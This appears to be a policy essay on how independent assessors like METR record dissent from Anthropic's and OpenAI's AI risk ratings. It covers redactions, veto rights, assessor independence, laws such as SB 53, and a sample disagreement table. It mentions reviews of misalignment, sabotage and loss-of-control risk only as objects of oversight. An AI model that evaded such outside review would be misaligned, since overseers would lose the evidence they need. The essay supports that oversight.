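| METR's wording, as Brinsa gives it | Most staff on the assessment judged that capabilities on well-specified tasks were likely improving about twice as fast | The number of dissenters |
| Bot Mutiny | METR "concludes" this, but would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 | The word "most" |
| Mowshowitz | Roughly twice the rate, with a "CI" of about 1.3 to 3 | The difference between a judgement and a calculated interval |
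| AP's summary | Anthropic is developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year ago | The range, the dissent and the limit to well-specified tasks |

AP (2026) was writing for a general audience and attributed the finding to an independent group, so its summary was reasonable. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is a much longer commentary, but it calls the range from 1.3 to 3 a "CI", which normally means a confidence interval. That range expressed what would not surprise METR. The only interval of that kind METR calculated was 1.5 to 2.8, for the benchmark index. Neither change was dishonest. A publisher can reduce such losses by writing the one-sentence summary itself and including the disagreement.

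Summaries can also make it unclear whether a rating has changed. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that the rating for automated research stayed at "low", but that Anthropic was less confident in it because its best task-based tests had become too easy. However, METR had described the February rating for Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low". Someone who read only the post would think that the rating had not changed, while someone who also read METR's review would suspect that the risk had gone up a level. Anthropic could prevent this confusion by printing the old and new ratings side by side, with the models each one covers.

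Criticism can also be lost when a report is revised. If a reviewer finds a fault, the company corrects it, and the reviewer publishes a review of only the corrected text, later readers won't know the fault existed. METR avoided this twice. For the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) published one review of the version dated February 11 and another of the version dated March 3, with an appendix listing the differences between the reviews. In May it again published an original and an updated review, and recommended the original. Even the updated one, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

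A company's right to edit or block a review can affect what readers see even when the company rarely uses it. In September 2026, METR (2026) drafted a summary of its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic could edit before METR signed off on the result. In October, Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review of the section on misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) in Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic made no redactions, and that METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but did not change any conclusions.

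That statement answers the obvious question about the October review, but readers can't learn from it about reviews that a company might block, since those would never appear. Suppose outside assessors write ten reviews of a company, six favourable and four critical, and the company vetoes two of the critical ones. The public then sees six favourable reviews out of eight, or 75% instead of 60%. There is no evidence that Anthropic has done this. To rule it out, a company could publish a list of every review it has agreed to, including any it later stopped.

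Redactions had the largest effect in November. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said it was trying to remove information that could help other developers move faster. The withheld material included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal.

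Anthropic's reason is serious, because if the evidence shows how to accelerate AI research, publishing it could increase the risk the report is about. But the redactions make any disagreement harder to judge. METR said that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Outsiders can't offer another interpretation of data they haven't seen. The missing analysis of bottlenecks is especially important, because a forecast of further acceleration depends on whether anything will slow it down.

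In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written before these redactions, Cotra argued that nobody can develop safety standards based on opaque judgement. Companies don't yet make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, so an auditor's verdict depends heavily on interpretation. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought they were acceptable in exchange for the access, and suggested that Congress subpoena the full report. Showing the evidence to a public body or a second assessor would help test METR's interpretation without giving competitors the evidence.

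An assessor can lose the chance to dissent before reaching a view. Midway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not reached a conclusion about the split, so the right label is "not assessed", with a note that Anthropic withdrew the check. Otherwise, a reader who sees no criticism of the split may assume that METR looked at it and was satisfied. Categories that nobody includes cause a similar problem. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the August report leaves cyberattacks out of its core threats.

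Dissent can also come too late. METR's two reviews of the August report appeared 67 and 83 days after it. By then, METR had published evaluations of two newer models, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, and the first news stories had already repeated the company's wording. Sharing a draft with the reviewer and publishing the report and review together would solve this, though it might delay a report that people need soon. A simpler remedy is to mark the rating "outside review pending" and add the result later.

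### What outside assessors may publish

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced new terms for outside assessors. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it was commercially sensitive or useful to malicious people. Anthropic therefore gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members received company equipment and workspace.

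A Ukrainian news report by Dmytro Sizov (2026) quotes the publication terms. Anthropic can't veto METR's work, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about the design of its models. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it considers them justified, without revealing what they cover.

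OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

| Arrangement | What the company may do | What readers learn about it |
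|---|---|---|
| METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Review and edit the summary | METR disclosed this and signed off on the final text |
| METR's misalignment review, October | Veto the review or redact any part | METR said there were no redactions and no changed conclusions |
| METR's two reports on automated research, November | Redact any non-public information | METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on it |
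| Anthropic's terms for METR, announced in October | Require redactions in narrow categories, but not veto publication | METR may say whether a redaction is justified |
| OpenAI's terms, announced in November | Redact confidential information and ask for delays | The assessors publish independently |

As written, Anthropic's October terms protect dissent best, because the categories for redaction are narrow and METR can object in public. But Anthropic still had the right to redact any non-public information in the reports METR published in November, three weeks after the announcement. Even under the narrower terms, some of the missing evidence might have stayed unpublished, since some of it may concern the design of Anthropic's models. The company's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

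OpenAI's four assessors could disagree with one another as well as with the company, which would tell readers much more than a single review. But this works only if at least two of them answer the same question. If each has a separate scope, readers can't tell whether the outside assessors agree. "Confidential information" could also cover far more than Anthropic's list. A requested delay may matter if a company replaces its models every few months.

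A good redaction statement can be short. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which studied four AI companies, states that the companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions other than what it points out. Readers can then treat an unmarked passage as complete. Without such a statement, they can't tell whether an assessor had no objections or wasn't allowed to publish them.

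### Is METR independent enough to dissent?

Publication rights don't help if an assessor would rather not use them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers the title's question with a flat no. The post makes several objections:

- **Social ties.** METR has itself disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared building that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.
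- **Size.** METR has about 35 employees, and only some of them evaluate models. Anthropic employs thousands.
- **Money.** METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is what they sell. It also received $10 million through a programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main donors have invested in Anthropic.
- **Access.** Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, which a bank can't do to its regulator.

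The funding argument is partly speculative, and Gyges admits having no proof that the donors meant the $10 million for METR. METR is funded by donations and has a policy of reducing conflicts of interest and disclosing any that remain. In August 2026 it reported commitments of around $71 million over six months, so it probably doesn't depend on a single $10 million grant, although who the donors are matters more than the total.

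In the November study, one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. Following the policy, METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times, which is enough for a serious investigation of one question but not for general supervision of the company.

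Evaluators can't evaluate anything without access, so they have a reason to phrase criticism gently. This objection is the hardest to answer because it doesn't require anyone to act in bad faith. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

METR's published reviews are mixed evidence of its independence from Anthropic. It called the evidence in one report inadequate, contradicted Anthropic's public wording on the threshold and complained about the redactions. A captive reviewer would be unlikely to do any of these. But METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk in all four reviews in the first table. It would have agreed if the risk was low, but also if it was reluctant to contest the rating that mattered most. To find out which, a second assessor with different funders and no social ties to Anthropic would need to rate the same private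 evidence, and both ratings would need to be published.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for an outside review. Mowshowitz noted in August that the Trust had not done so for the latest report, and thought it should at least do so next time.

### The International AI Safety Report and the law

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews research by many people rather than rating a single company's models. It mostly records disagreement in the text, as a spread of opinion. For instance, it says that experts differ widely on how likely it is that people could lose control of AI, and it describes economists' conflicting expectations about jobs. Readers can see that these questions are contested, but not how many of the report's contributors hold each view, or who they are. An anonymous poll of the contributors on the main disputed questions, published as counts, would add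 a lot for very little work.

The main laws on frontier AI also have no separate provision for recording dissent. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. The summary must cover the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer could therefore write that METR had reviewed its assessment without adding that METR found the evidence inadequate.

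Two other parts of the California law may help. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company would take a legal risk by claiming an assessor's support that it did not have. If a developer redacts a document that the law requires, it must keep the full text for five years and, as far as it safely can, describe and justify the redaction. An official could later check whether the redacted passage contained a dissent.

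New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A disagreement about a rating is not an incident, so developers would not have to report it. Illinois comes closer to exposing such disagreements. Its SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit adds a second opinion, but a single auditor's report won't show whether another auditor, or the members of the audit team, would have reached the same conclusion.

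The EU's voluntary code goes further in one respect. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* asks developers to include any available reports by independent outside evaluators in the model report they send to the European AI Office. Evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, and passing on a report doesn't mean the developer endorses it. An outside assessor's written dissent should therefore reach the regulator. But the public may see only a summary, and the code doesn't ask developers to tally disagreement among their own staff.

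None of these provisions requires a developer to state that its assessors disagreed. The voluntary STREAM standard does, and lawmakers could copy its rule almost unchanged. Requiring developers to say when there was no notable disagreement is important because it gives readers a statement they can check instead of silence.

### A sample entry for the November case

Here is how a report could record the November case. The statuses follow the rule for contested and agreed ratings, which requires at least two assessors.

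| Question | Anthropic, August 2026 | METR, November 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Level of risk:** how high was the catastrophic risk from automated research? | Low | Low | Agreed, two assessors |
| **Evidence:** can readers check the rating from what is public? | Not fully; the public report is redacted | Not fully; the review also used private data | Agreed that they can't |
| **Argument:** is "not yet by a factor of 2" a good summary of the evidence? | Yes | No; "roughly two" would be more informative | Contested |
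| **Threshold:** had the models crossed the early warning threshold by July 15? | Public report: speed-up below 2. Private report: plausibly above 2 | Plausible | Contested on the public wording; close to shared uncertainty on the private wording |

The other fields apply to all four questions.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Models | Those that Anthropic had on July 15, 2026 |
| Rubric | The threshold in the July 2026 policy; Anthropic to confirm whether "2" means twice the past rate or twice the rate without AI |
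| Evidence seen | METR: the private risk report and other internal data. Public: the redacted report and METR's reviews |
| Redactions | Anthropic could redact any non-public information; METR describes the redactions that mattered to its conclusions |
| Differences within METR | In the companion study, most staff put current progress at about twice the past rate; METR to add the number who disagreed and their estimates |
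| Conflicts of interest | One member of the companion study's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic; a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work |
| Withdrawn items | The division of computing power between capabilities and safety: not assessed |
| Next review | With the next risk report, due by February 2027 |

A journalist or minister will probably want one sentence, so the entry should include one: "Anthropic and METR both rate the risk from the July models as low, but METR thinks they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, and readers can't see all the evidence."
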